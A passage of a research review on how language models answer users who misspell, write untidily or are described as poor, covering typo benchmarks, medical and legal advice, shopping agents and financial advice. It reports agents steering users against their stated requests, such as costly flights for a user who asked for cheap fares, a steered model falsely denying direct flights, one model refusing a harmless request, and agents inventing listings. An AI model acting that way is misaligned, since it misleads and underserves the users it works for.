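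The results were less consistent for open-ended requests. An LLM judge scored GPT-5.2's conversational replies at 4.40 out of 5 for the original prompts, 3.93 for prompts in a second-language style and 4.18 for prompts with the heaviest typing errors. On a test of following exact instructions, those errors cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 78% to 53%, the largest drop of any model. Some of the errors probably changed words that the instructions told the model to use.

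### Speaking instead of typing

People who find writing hard may prefer to dictate. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compares typing mistakes with spoken phrasing. A language model rewrote test questions either as casual speech, with "um", false starts and long run-on sentences, or as a prepared talk. Simple programs added typing errors to the same questions without changing the numbers. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, then answered six sets of questions on maths, coding, science and common misconceptions.

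Casual speech produced a statistically reliable drop in accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, and a reliable rise in one. On average it lowered accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, about twice as much as a prepared talk did. Hitting a neighbouring key lowered accuracy by about 3 points, and other common slips, such as doubling a letter or missing a space, lowered it by less.

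One of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers shows how speech can mislead a model. A maths question asked how many plays remained on two DVDs that had been played 356 and 135 times. The written version stated in its own sentence that a DVD lasts for 1,000 plays, and the model correctly answered 1,509. The spoken version put that fact in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied the 1,000-play limit to the two DVDs together and answered 509.

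Hu and colleagues checked 20 such failures by hand and found no arithmetic mistakes. In 11, the model had attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it, as with the DVDs. In five, it had lost track of the final question. In three, the rewriting had changed the meaning, so model errors don't account for all of the measured loss.

Removing "um" and "like" afterwards did not help, while removing capitals and punctuation from well-constructed written questions did little harm. The main problem seems to be the run-on structure, which also matters for typed messages because some people type the way they talk. The tenant's missing capitals are unlikely to affect the answer, but running the notice, the arrears and a dispute about repairs into one long sentence might.

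Some dictation tools use a language model to tidy up the user's speech, which can make the answers worse. The most damaging change in the experiment was compressing casual speech into a short, textbook-style question, which lowered scores by about 15 points on average. A separate check found that this compression changed what the user was asking in roughly a quarter of cases.

The experiment used no speech, so it leaves out the errors that speech recognition makes with unfamiliar accents. The team also warns against assuming that the much stronger models behind commercial voice assistants would show losses of the same size.

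### Do more capable models cope better?

Larger models usually cope better with misspelled words. At the highest rate of typing errors, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 6 to 7 points in maths, while the two small models lost about 19. Zhao and colleagues found a similar trend within families of open models. With 10% typing errors, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. The loss also shrank with model size in OLMo 2, from 9.5% to 4.3%, but Qwen3 showed no clear trend. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found that larger models also lost less accuracy in French than smaller ones from the same family.

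A model's accuracy on clean text doesn't reliably predict how well it handles typing errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wanted. Qwen2 7B was the most accurate on clean requests, but typing errors reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced Qwen2.5 7B's. *LANTERN* (2026) found no reliable link between size and resistance to typing errors among small models.

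The results for closed frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, are less reassuring than GPT-5.2's maths scores. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that such models lost about as much accuracy as open ones when prompts contained typing errors or odd spacing. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4's average score on four tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when one word in ten had a letter replaced by a neighbouring key, and to 85.8% when one word in ten had two letters swapped.

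Part of the difference comes from numbers. Zhu and colleagues allowed errors in numbers, and swapped characters lowered GPT-5.4's maths score by 15 points. GPT-5.2 lost 1.3 points on the same test at the same error rate when the numbers were left intact. In four smaller models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a swap changed a number, compared with 33% when it changed something else. If the tenant types "01 days" instead of "10 days", the message contains a wrong fact, and a better model can do no more than request clarification.

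Neighbouring-key errors also lowered GPT-5.4's scores by 11 points in reading comprehension and 16 in everyday physical reasoning, so numbers don't explain everything. Each test had only 100 questions, so these figures could be several points off.

It isn't clear whether letting a model reason before answering helps. Reasoning increased the average loss that neighbouring-key errors caused in GPT-5.4 from 9.3 to 14.7 points. In Qwen3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that reasoning cut the loss in maths from 6.8 to 1.8 points, but cut the loss from casual speech only from 6.4 to 5.5. Both comparisons used few questions.

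FABLE covers 34 models but cannot show whether more capable models handle weak prompts better, because Zhou and colleagues fitted an equation in which weak prompts have the same effect on small and large models. Their data could be used to test whether the gap between weak and strong prompts shrinks as models get larger.

Ordinary misspelling probably makes answers only slightly less accurate for poorer users, on average. Suppose again that 20% of their prompts and 10% of richer users' prompts are misspelled, this time at the rate that lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 1.3 points. Accuracy would then be 0.13 points lower for poorer users than for richer ones. Leaving out details could matter much more, but there is little sign that poorer people do this more often. In the survey by Bassignana and colleagues, poorer people's prompts were longer than richer people's.

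## Medical and legal questions from people who write untidily or are described as poor

A patient who is wrongly told that a symptom can wait may be harmed, so small changes in a model's answers matter more in medicine than on a school maths test. Some researchers have looked for such changes by making patients' messages untidier or less technical. Others have added a label such as "low income" to the description of a patient. Researchers have tested legal advice much less.

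### Untidy messages about symptoms

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took health questions from two collections. One contained 61 cases of cancer patients, written by GPT-4, each with a short medical record and a message from the patient. The other contained 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The team made nine edited versions of each question:

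- Typing errors: a simple program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions in the text.
- Extra spaces: the program inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions.
- Capitals and punctuation: one version was all in lower case, one was all in capitals, and one had exclamation marks instead of full stops.
- Uncertain language: Llama 3 8B added words such as "maybe" and "suppose".
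- Colourful language: Llama 3 8B added exclamations such as "wow" and stress words such as "really".
- Gender: Llama 3 8B swapped the patient's gender in one version and removed signs of it in another.

The researchers used typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little skill with computers. They used uncertain language to represent anxious patients and colourful language to represent dramatic ones. They did not vary income or schooling.

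One of the cancer patients is a 51-year-old woman with melanoma, a skin cancer, who started two immunotherapy drugs a month ago. She has had a rash on her arms and legs for a few days and asks whether it is a side effect or something else she should worry about. In the version with typing errors, "past few days" becomes "pastV feWw days" and "something" becomes "somekthing". The colourful version opens with "Oh god", and the uncertain one ends with "I'm not sure". Her medical record is the same in all three versions.

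GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med, a smaller medical model, were prompted to answer the messages as an oncologist or a primary care doctor. Llama 3 8B then labeled whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a further resource such as a test.

The paper doesn't include any replies to the woman with the rash, so this example of the scoring is invented. Suppose a model tells her to see her cancer team, but tells her to use a moisturiser at home when the same message contains typing errors. This counts as changed advice and as reduced care. If clinicians thought she needed to be seen, the second reply also counts as an error. The researchers had clinicians' answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

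To allow for random variation in the replies, the team subtracted a background rate:

effect of an edit = share of advice that changed after the edit − share that changed when the model answered the original again.

The table shows the results for advice on managing the problem at home, in percentage points. The last column covers only cases with clinicians' answers.

| Edit | Any change in advice | Change towards staying at home | Wrong change towards staying at home |
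|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The paper's headline figure of 7% to 9% comes from the first column, which counts changes in both directions. Typing errors made the advice less stable but did not significantly increase how often models told patients to stay at home. They did slightly increase how often that advice was wrong.

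Writing in lower case pushed advice towards staying at home more than misspelling did. This is surprising because Hu and colleagues found that removing capitals and punctuation from test questions did little harm. A model that associated untidy writing with little education would presumably react to misspellings at least as strongly as to missing capitals, so the pattern looks more like general sensitivity to wording. Gourabathina and colleagues likewise describe the models as brittle and do not claim that any particular edit will reliably push advice in one direction. The overall accuracy of the advice did not change, so the edits must have corrected some answers and made others wrong.

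The edits affected women more than men. After an edit, models were more likely to wrongly steer female patients away from care, and extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. The team also removed signs of gender from the messages and had the models classify each patient as male or female. Advice differed between the two groups, although even the best model classified patients correctly only 55% of the time.

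Some of the edits introduced errors. In the printed example with extra spaces, the word "male" appears twice in the middle of the woman's message. In the version that was supposed to remove her gender, her record lists her as male. If such errors were common, some of the measured effects came from contradictory information rather than untidy typing.

A repeat of the experiment with random sampling turned off is also hard to interpret. The paper reports that the advice about managing at home changed in 24.8% of cases with typing errors, but also in 24.0% of unedited cases, where by definition nothing should have changed.

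In another experiment, the models diagnosed patients in 1,333 exam-style cases, sometimes by talking with a simulated patient. Each type of edit lowered accuracy by about 5% to 9%, with typing errors lowering it by about 7%. Clinicians wrote these cases, so the cases are less like patients' own messages than the Reddit posts are.

Doctors might also have changed their advice when a patient sounded unsure, but no clinicians answered the edited messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) collects treatment decisions from both people and models after similar edits, so the two can be compared.

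### The same emergency patient with different labels

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how models respond to explicit descriptions of a patient's background. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with 32 backgrounds, including low income, high income and homelessness, and kept the clinical details the same. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment.

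The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that covers the same experiment, reports that the models also directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment. They recommended mental-health assessment six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. The patterns appeared in all nine models.

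*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 treated patients from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended fewer advanced tests for them.

The results were different for OpenEvidence, a tool based on medical literature that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, from May 2026, tested it with 100 cases and 20 labels from the same benchmark. OpenEvidence's recommendations on urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across labels. But it recommended mental-health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about patients labelled homeless, compared with 9% when the patient had no label.

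Gaps can also run in the opposite direction. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 invented cases of emergency-department patients with dizziness. Labelling a patient homeless lowered mental-health referrals by 7.7 percentage points. Labelling a patient low-income raised brain scans by 4.0 points, so an auditor who tested only dizziness would conclude that poorer patients get more scans.

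Information about money may also matter more than information about schooling. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on several medical tasks. Biases linked to income and health insurance were more common than those linked to education.

Some of the largest gaps in recent models come from a much smaller test. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) gave two epilepsy cases to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In the first case, a patient has fallen and shaken uncontrollably three times, and brain tests are normal. The patient is described either as a male banker from Texas or as an undocumented woman from Mexico who "smells terrible" and wears dirty clothes. The models diagnosed epilepsy, which the researchers counted as correct, in 58%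 of responses about the banker and 13% of those about the woman.

In the second case, a patient on epilepsy medication has had another seizure, and the researchers counted advice to adjust the medication as correct. The models gave that advice in 63% of responses about an investment banker with a gold watch and 38% of those about an unemployed woman in tattered clothes.

These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they do not show the effect of poverty alone, because the patients also differ in sex and national origin, and in the first case in immigration status. Seizures that are not caused by epilepsy are more common in women, so changing the patient's sex could account for part of the gap in diagnosis. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 never diagnosed epilepsy in either version of the first case, and always gave the correct advice in both versions of the second. Two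 cases are too few to show how often such gaps would occur in a hospital.

### Which differences a doctor could justify

A doctor could justify some of the extra urgency for homeless patients. Someone who sleeps outdoors may have nowhere to keep an infected wound clean and no easy way to return if it gets worse, so it makes sense to treat them sooner than a housed patient with the same wound.

Mental-health screening is harder to judge. Homeless people have higher rates of mental illness, so offering an assessment can be good care. But recommending an assessment in about 80% of responses, across a range of emergencies, suggests that the label matters more than the symptoms. These recommendations could also do harm if they lead a busy doctor to mistake chest pain for anxiety.

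The difference in scans is the hardest to justify, because a patient's income doesn't show whether a blow to the head has caused bleeding. A doctor might reasonably discuss the price of a scan with a patient who has to pay for it, but should still say that the scan is advisable. But a gap between rich and poor patients doesn't by itself show which group got worse care. CT scans involve radiation and can lead to unnecessary treatment, so a model may be recommending too many for rich patients instead of too few for poor ones.

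In all these tests of labels, the model advised on a patient's case instead of answering the patient. A doctor can overrule such advice, but the patient may never see it and so may have no chance to object. As with dialect, a biased decision about someone doesn't show how well the model would answer that person's own question.

### When patients ask for themselves

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 descriptions of patients. Each had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had problems with insurance, transport or work that made it harder to get care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring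 at home to going to the emergency department.

Mentioning a barrier had no significant effect on its choices. That is mildly reassuring, but the margins of error were wide. In one of the two comparisons, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 1.95, where 1 means no effect. The test did detect a large effect of reassurance from friends or relatives. In borderline cases, the level of urgency changed in 13% of responses with this reassurance, compared with 3% without it, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

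ChatGPT Health also made serious mistakes whatever the patient's background. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it rated the case as less urgent than doctors had, although these responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a complication of diabetes. Someone who can't afford to see a doctor is less likely to find out that such advice is wrong.

ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency 55% of the time when given only symptoms and history, and 78% of the time when also given findings such as blood test results and vital signs. The extra findings did not help in emergencies. Still, users who couldn't afford tests may get less accurate advice because they have less to tell the chatbot.

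Wording also matters, according to *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study looked at signs of health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. It took 60 low-risk questions on subjects such as vaccines and hives and wrote each in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial styles, and in ways that suggested high or low health literacy. The high-literacy versions used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy ones were less technical and less organised. With different openings and framings, this made 4,320 prompts.

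The five models answered all the questions, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five left out more medical substance when answering the low-literacy versions. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and low-literacy wording worsened the scores by 0.12 points for missing medical substance, 0.10 for completeness and 0.08 for practical next steps. The judge's scores for missing substance matched human scores exactly in 82% of the checked answers and were never more than one point off.

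These differences are small. On the same scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.79 points worse on average than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the choice of model mattered nearly seven times as much as the wording. Colloquial phrasing did not affect how much substance the answers left out. The models seem to have responded to the lack of technical terms and structure, not to informality.

Part of the gap may come from models sensibly tailoring their answers to the question. A person who asks about a vaccine's "immune protection mechanism" is asking for a more technical answer than someone who asks how the jab works. The high-literacy prompts also gave clearer context, which may have helped the models. It is reasonable to omit cell biology the user did not ask for, but not advice on when to see a doctor.

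Xu and colleagues also collected 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The models that left out more in the main test also tended to leave out more when answering these posts. This supports the ranking of the models, but it does not show that real people with low health literacy get less complete answers than other people do.

Studies with real users often miss the people this report is about. *ReLay* (2026), which studied health summaries that a language model tailored to each reader, surveyed 128 people, more than a third of whom used AI every day. The researchers acknowledge that these participants may have been more health-literate than the general population.

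Other researchers simulate patients. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a model plays a patient who is leaving hospital and needs instructions explained. The low-literacy patient misreads how often to take medicine and nods along to hide confusion. A test with one question and one answer can't capture this behaviour, which matters because someone who hides confusion won't ask a follow-up question. But a simulated patient behaves this way only because researchers told it to, so the simulation can't show how common the problem is.

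Controlled studies cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that real users under-report their symptoms and misapply even correct advice. A chatbot could therefore give everyone equally good answers and still help some people less. Measuring this would require a trial that recruits people who struggle with medical forms, lets them type their own questions and checks what they decide to do.

### Legal help without a lawyer

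Many people who ask a chatbot about an eviction have no lawyer to check the answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a report that 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013. About three quarters of all civil cases in US state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer, and these people tend to have lower incomes. Lou and Shin argue that current tests of legal AI cannot show how well models serve them.

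Tests such as LegalBench and LEXam present legal questions with the relevant facts in order and the irrelevant ones removed. Legal experts have therefore done much of a lawyer's work before the model receives the question. Lou and Shin say that the scores show the upper limit of a model's performance, but people without lawyers depend on the lower limit.

They support this with evidence about what people write without legal help. In a survey, US federal judges and court clerks complained that filings by people without lawyers were hard to read, left out important facts or buried them in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people were worse than trained lawyers at reporting legally relevant details, although both groups worked from the same facts. Research on language models in general suggests that they have difficulty with this kind of writing, because they can overlook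 facts in the middle of a long prompt and often guess at missing information instead of asking for it.

Lou and Shin also suggest that the gap could grow as models improve. They cite a 2025 finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they could not answer. Lawyers would benefit from the better reasoning, but a tenant who left out a key fact might get a wrong answer stated more confidently.

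The first part of this argument is convincing. A good score on tidy exam questions is weak evidence that a model can handle a rambling account of a dispute with a landlord. The claim that the gap will grow is only a prediction. Better models might also get better at finding the important fact in a long story, and larger models usually cope better with misspelling. Even if the gap grew, tenants could still get better help than they do now.

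Lou and Shin argue for much more than they measured. They gave 100 multiple-choice law school exam questions from LEXam to three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini). In one experiment they added a typing error to every second, third or fourth word. In another they surrounded the question with sentences describing beautiful scenery, or scattered them through it. Accuracy generally fell, though it didn't always fall further as the number of errors rose, which is unsurprising with only 100 questions. The ranking of the models also changed.

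The errors were also far denser than in the tenant's message about the "evicton notice". The paper's printed example is supposed to have one error every four words but has one about every two. The scenery also doesn't closely resemble what people add to legal questions. A tenant is more likely to mention an argument about a broken boiler, which might or might not affect the case. Lou and Shin expect such details to confuse models more than scenery does, but they did not test this. They present their experiment as a starting point for discussion.

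They write that no one has yet measured, across several areas of law, how well models answer questions written the way people without lawyers write them. Tonneau and colleagues came close with their yes-or-no legal questions, but they did not vary which facts the user left out or buried.

A more direct test could build on the mock court experiment. Lay people and lawyers could describe the same eviction, current models could answer both versions, and lawyers who didn't know which version each answer came from could score the advice. This would show whether the advice addresses a ten-day deadline mentioned halfway through a complaint about the boiler, and whether it includes a question about the deadline when the tenant forgets to mention it.

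## Users with little money: travel and financial advice

A user's income affects which flight, insurance plan or investment suits them, but not whether their landlord needs a court order. Cheaper suggestions for poorer users are therefore weak evidence of worse help unless the assistant also ignored the user's request, got a fact wrong or left out something the user needed.

### Flights for wealthy and low-income users

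*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that shop for their users. These agents are language models that can use tools, such as a flight search or the user's email, before they answer. The team, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models.

Every agent searched the same list of 200 invented flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883. The team made similar lists of health insurance plans and of doctoral programmes in computer science.

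The 32 invented users were all called Alex. Each was either wealthy or living from payday to payday, and either a senior professional or an hourly or entry-level worker. They also differed in whether they had a chronic illness, whether they had recently been through an upheaval, and whether they lived in a rich or poor neighbourhood. The team used every combination, so each wealthy Alex had a low-income counterpart who was otherwise identical.

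Alex asked for a flight in one of four ways: "Find me a flight", "Find the cheapest", "Most comfortable" or "Under $200". None of these requests mentioned Alex's finances. In the main condition, the agent could look up each of the five facts about Alex with a tool, but nothing required it to. It then had to recommend five flights. For each model, the team computed

gap = average price recommended to the 16 wealthy users − average price recommended to the 16 low-income users.

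The table shows the gaps in the main condition, averaged over the four requests.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | Too few valid answers |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | $141 | $133 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | $138 | $195 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | Too few valid answers |
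| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5 mini | $74 | $124 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | $14 | $17 |
| GPT-5 nano | $13 | $56 |

The two smallest flight gaps have different explanations. Qwen3.5 2B looked up Alex's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5 nano looked them up in 87% but hardly used them, so a model can find that a user is rich without recommending more expensive flights.

The team also ran the agents with no information about Alex. Compared with that baseline, the agents recommended flights costing $85 more on average to wealthy users and $51 less to low-income users. They recommended insurance costing $172 a month more to wealthy users and $14 a month less to low-income users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance. Most of the gap therefore came from the agents steering wealthy users towards expensive options.

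### When the user asks for the cheapest flight

When asked to "Find the cheapest" flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users, so the wealthy users got worse help. That request leaves much less room for interpretation than "Find me a flight", where a price gap needn't harm anyone because a wealthy traveller may be glad to pay more for a direct flight in a better seat.

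When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus therefore mostly did what these users asked, and most of its $198 average gap must come from the other requests. An explicit limit such as "Under $200" brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These prices are averages over five recommended flights, so they don't show whether the list included the cheapest ticket. A wealthy user who saw the $91 flight first and four more expensive ones below it would have lost little. But Priyanshu and colleagues report that the agents usually offered the expensive flights without mentioning cheaper ones. In one example from the paper, the agent read three emails about money and recommended a $601 business-class seat to a user who had asked for an affordable fare.

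In some conditions, the team replaced Alex's profile with an inbox of ten emails. In the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing", the wealthy Alex had $847,000 in capital gains and the low-income Alex had $31,400 in wages. When agents could read the whole inbox, the average flight gap was about a third as large as with the profile. When they could read only two emails, some gaps grew. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with all ten, perhaps because models tended to open the emails about money first.

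Hiding the finances in Alex's profile almost eliminated the flight gap in every model. Hiding other facts generally did not, and hiding Alex's job raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. A user who tells an agent to ignore their employer but leaves their bank balance visible would gain little.

The team calls this behaviour "adversarial delegation", meaning that an agent uses what it knows about its user against the user's interests. They don't claim that the models intend to do this. The term fits the requests for the cheapest flight better than it fits the rest of the experiment, where the team acknowledges that wealthy users may have preferred the more expensive options.

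The experiment also had only two levels of wealth, both extreme, and no real customers. OpenAI said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). The results show what these models do with a financial profile when not told to ignore it, and a company could give its own product different instructions.

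### When the cheaper option costs more

For flights, the poorer user seems to get better advice. For insurance, a low price is a less reliable sign of good advice. Wealthy users tended to get plans with wider coverage and a lower deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying. In an invented example, one plan costs $150 a month with a $7,000 deductible, and another costs $350 a month with a $1,000 deductible. If the insurer pays everything above the deductible, someone with $8,000 of hospital bills would pay $8,800 over the year with the first plan and $5,200 with the second.

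A low-income user may have to choose the first plan because they can't afford $350 a month. But they should be told about the trade-off, just as a patient labelled low-income should be told that a scan is advisable even if its cost is a problem. The experiment measured the prices and features of the recommended plans, so it can't show how well the agents explained the trade-off, or whether they mentioned public insurance to users who might qualify.

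For doctoral programmes, agents tended to recommend higher-ranked ones to wealthy users and fully funded ones to low-income users. Funding is a sensible priority for someone with no savings, but leaving out a higher-ranked programme that would also have paid their costs could affect their whole career. Unlike with flights and insurance, having a profile changed these recommendations more for low-income users than for wealthy ones.

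### Changing a model's guess about class

In the flight experiment, the researchers told the model about Alex's wealth. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead looked for a model's internal estimate of the user's class and then changed it. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a fairly small model from 2023 with downloadable weights.

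They first had language models write 3,000 conversations between a chatbot and a lower-, middle- or upper-class user. As LLaMa2Chat processed each conversation, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these numbers. For each class, it computes

*p* = σ(*x* · *θ*),

where *x* is a list of 5,120 activations, *θ* is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The best probe identified the user's class in 97% of conversations that it had not seen in training.

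That figure probably overstates how well the model can guess real users' class. The invented conversations were supposed to reflect the user's class and probably exaggerated it. With real conversations, Kimi K2.6 did no better than chance at inferring education. Chen and colleagues also tried their system with 19 real people but did not collect their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check the system's guesses about class.

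To change the guess, the team added a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model wrote its answer:

new activations = *x* + *N* × *v*,

where *v* is the direction associated with a class, taken from a second set of probes, and *N* sets the strength of the push. The user's question stayed the same. This comes closer than rewriting a prompt to setting the user's background directly, which Jin and colleagues could not do.

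In one question, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. LLaMa2Chat originally suggested both direct and connecting flights, but when the researchers set the user's class to low, it said there were no direct flights. Someone who believed this might waste hours on a connection, or pay more for it than for a direct flight. A poorer traveller may well prefer a cheaper connecting flight, but that only justifies listing it first, not falsely saying that direct flights don't exist.

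The class setting also changed the answer when a user asked for three car brands that would suit them. With the class set to high, the model listed Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. With the class set to low, it refused this harmless request; its answer was that listing the "best" brands would be inappropriate, followed by general tips. One of the 19 participants, who could change the guess through a control panel, asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives and got an 8-day one after setting the class to low. A user with less money might need cheaper hotels, but this participant had still asked for ten days.

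Chen and colleagues tested 30 questions whose answers might reasonably vary with class. GPT-4 correctly matched each of the two answers to its class for 97% of the questions, so the push reliably changed the answers. The team did not count how many changes left the poorer user worse off.

The push may also have been stronger than any guess the model would make in an ordinary conversation, and it may have changed more than class. With the class set to high, the answer about cars opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" So the Hawaii example shows how a guess about class could produce a false answer, but not how often this happens. An agent that searches a current list of flights should be less likely to make this mistake than a model answering from memory, although some of the Gemini models in the flight experiment invented listings.

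### A lifetime of financial advice

Bad advice about a flight costs a few hundred dollars once, but advice about saving can make a much larger difference because returns build up over decades. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated that difference by simulating people who follow a chatbot's advice throughout their lives.

The team recruited about 1,000 US adults through Prolific and asked each to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest their savings. Using people's own messages avoids the caricatures that models write when imitating users.

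Each simulated person starts at age 22 with no savings. The paper shows how one year works:

1. The simulated person is 22, has a job and earns $29,480.
2. A program picks messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status. This one earned $30,000 at 23 and wanted to invest in a "somewhat safe way". The program replaces the respondent's age and income with those of the simulated person.
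3. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words. It suggests an emergency fund, saving 15% to 30% of income and buying a low-cost fund that holds many companies' shares.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, turns the advice into amounts. The person spends $22,847 and saves $6,633, of which $1,000 goes into safe assets and $5,633 into shares.
5. The simulation draws a change in pay, a possible job loss and returns on the investments. The person turns 23 earning $36,528, with $1,020 in safe assets and $6,247 in shares.

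The program repeats these steps every year up to age 89 for 1,000 simulated people, picking new messages each time. To compare two groups of respondents, the team ran the simulation once with each group's messages and gave each simulated person the same luck in both runs. Any difference in wealth therefore came from what the groups wrote and how GPT-5.2 responded.

The advice was good overall. A third of the respondents owned no shares and many had little saved, while almost everyone in the simulation had built up substantial savings by age 30. The advice was weaker after a job loss, when simulated people cut their spending by about half even if they had savings they could have used. When the researchers replaced the respondents' messages with a detailed prompt that set out the person's finances and the economic assumptions, the cut was smaller and spending recovered faster.

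### Financial literacy

The researchers also tested respondents' financial literacy and split them into high and low scorers. When the messages came from low scorers, simulated people had $45,878 (4.11%) less at age 60 than when they came from high scorers. The dollar difference was statistically significant only at a lenient 10% threshold, but the evidence for the percentage difference was stronger.

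The low-scoring group ended up with less simulated wealth, despite saving no less, because GPT-5.2 advised them to put 2.35 percentage points less of their savings into risky assets, mostly shares. Shares usually earn more over a working life but can fall sharply, so some people may have good reason to hold fewer. However, the simulated people in the two runs had the same luck and a similar range of incomes, so the advice was not simply a response to a low income.

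*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), an account of the study written for Stanford, reports that people with low financial literacy said less about their situation and so got less personalised advice. The tenant who leaves out the ten days and the arrears has the same problem. GPT-5.2 could not ask for the missing facts, because each respondent wrote all three messages in advance. Real users can answer follow-up questions, so a chatbot that asks good ones might narrow the gap.

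Respondents who had not recently used AI for financial advice had a larger loss. Their messages led to $99,797 (5.71%) less at age 60, mainly because GPT-5.2 advised saving less. This could matter for poorer people, who use chatbots less than richer people do. But people without this experience may also differ in other ways, which the study didn't separate from inexperience.

Neither comparison measures the effect of being poor, because financial literacy is not the same as income and the survey had too few of the lowest earners. In the simulation, people following the advice built up over $1 million by retirement, so the study offers little evidence about someone who can't save at all and wants to know which bill to pay first.

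### Demand and supply

Two groups may get different advice because they ask for different things or because the model treats them differently. Choukhmane and colleagues call the first part of the difference demand and the second supply. They measured both parts of the gender difference in advice.

They used the 83% of respondents' messages that did not mention the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Half the messages written by men, roughly, therefore claimed to come from women, and the reverse. A small example with invented numbers shows how this separates the two parts. Suppose the model recommends the following average percentages of savings in shares:

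| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Messages written by men | 66% | 65% |
| Messages written by women | 64% | 63% |

A man who writes his own message and gives his gender gets 66%, and a woman who does the same gets 63%. Demand accounts for 2 points of this 3-point gap, which is how much the share falls down either column, where only the messages change. Supply accounts for the other point, which is how much the share falls across either row, where only the label changes.

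Choukhmane and colleagues estimated both parts at once with the equation

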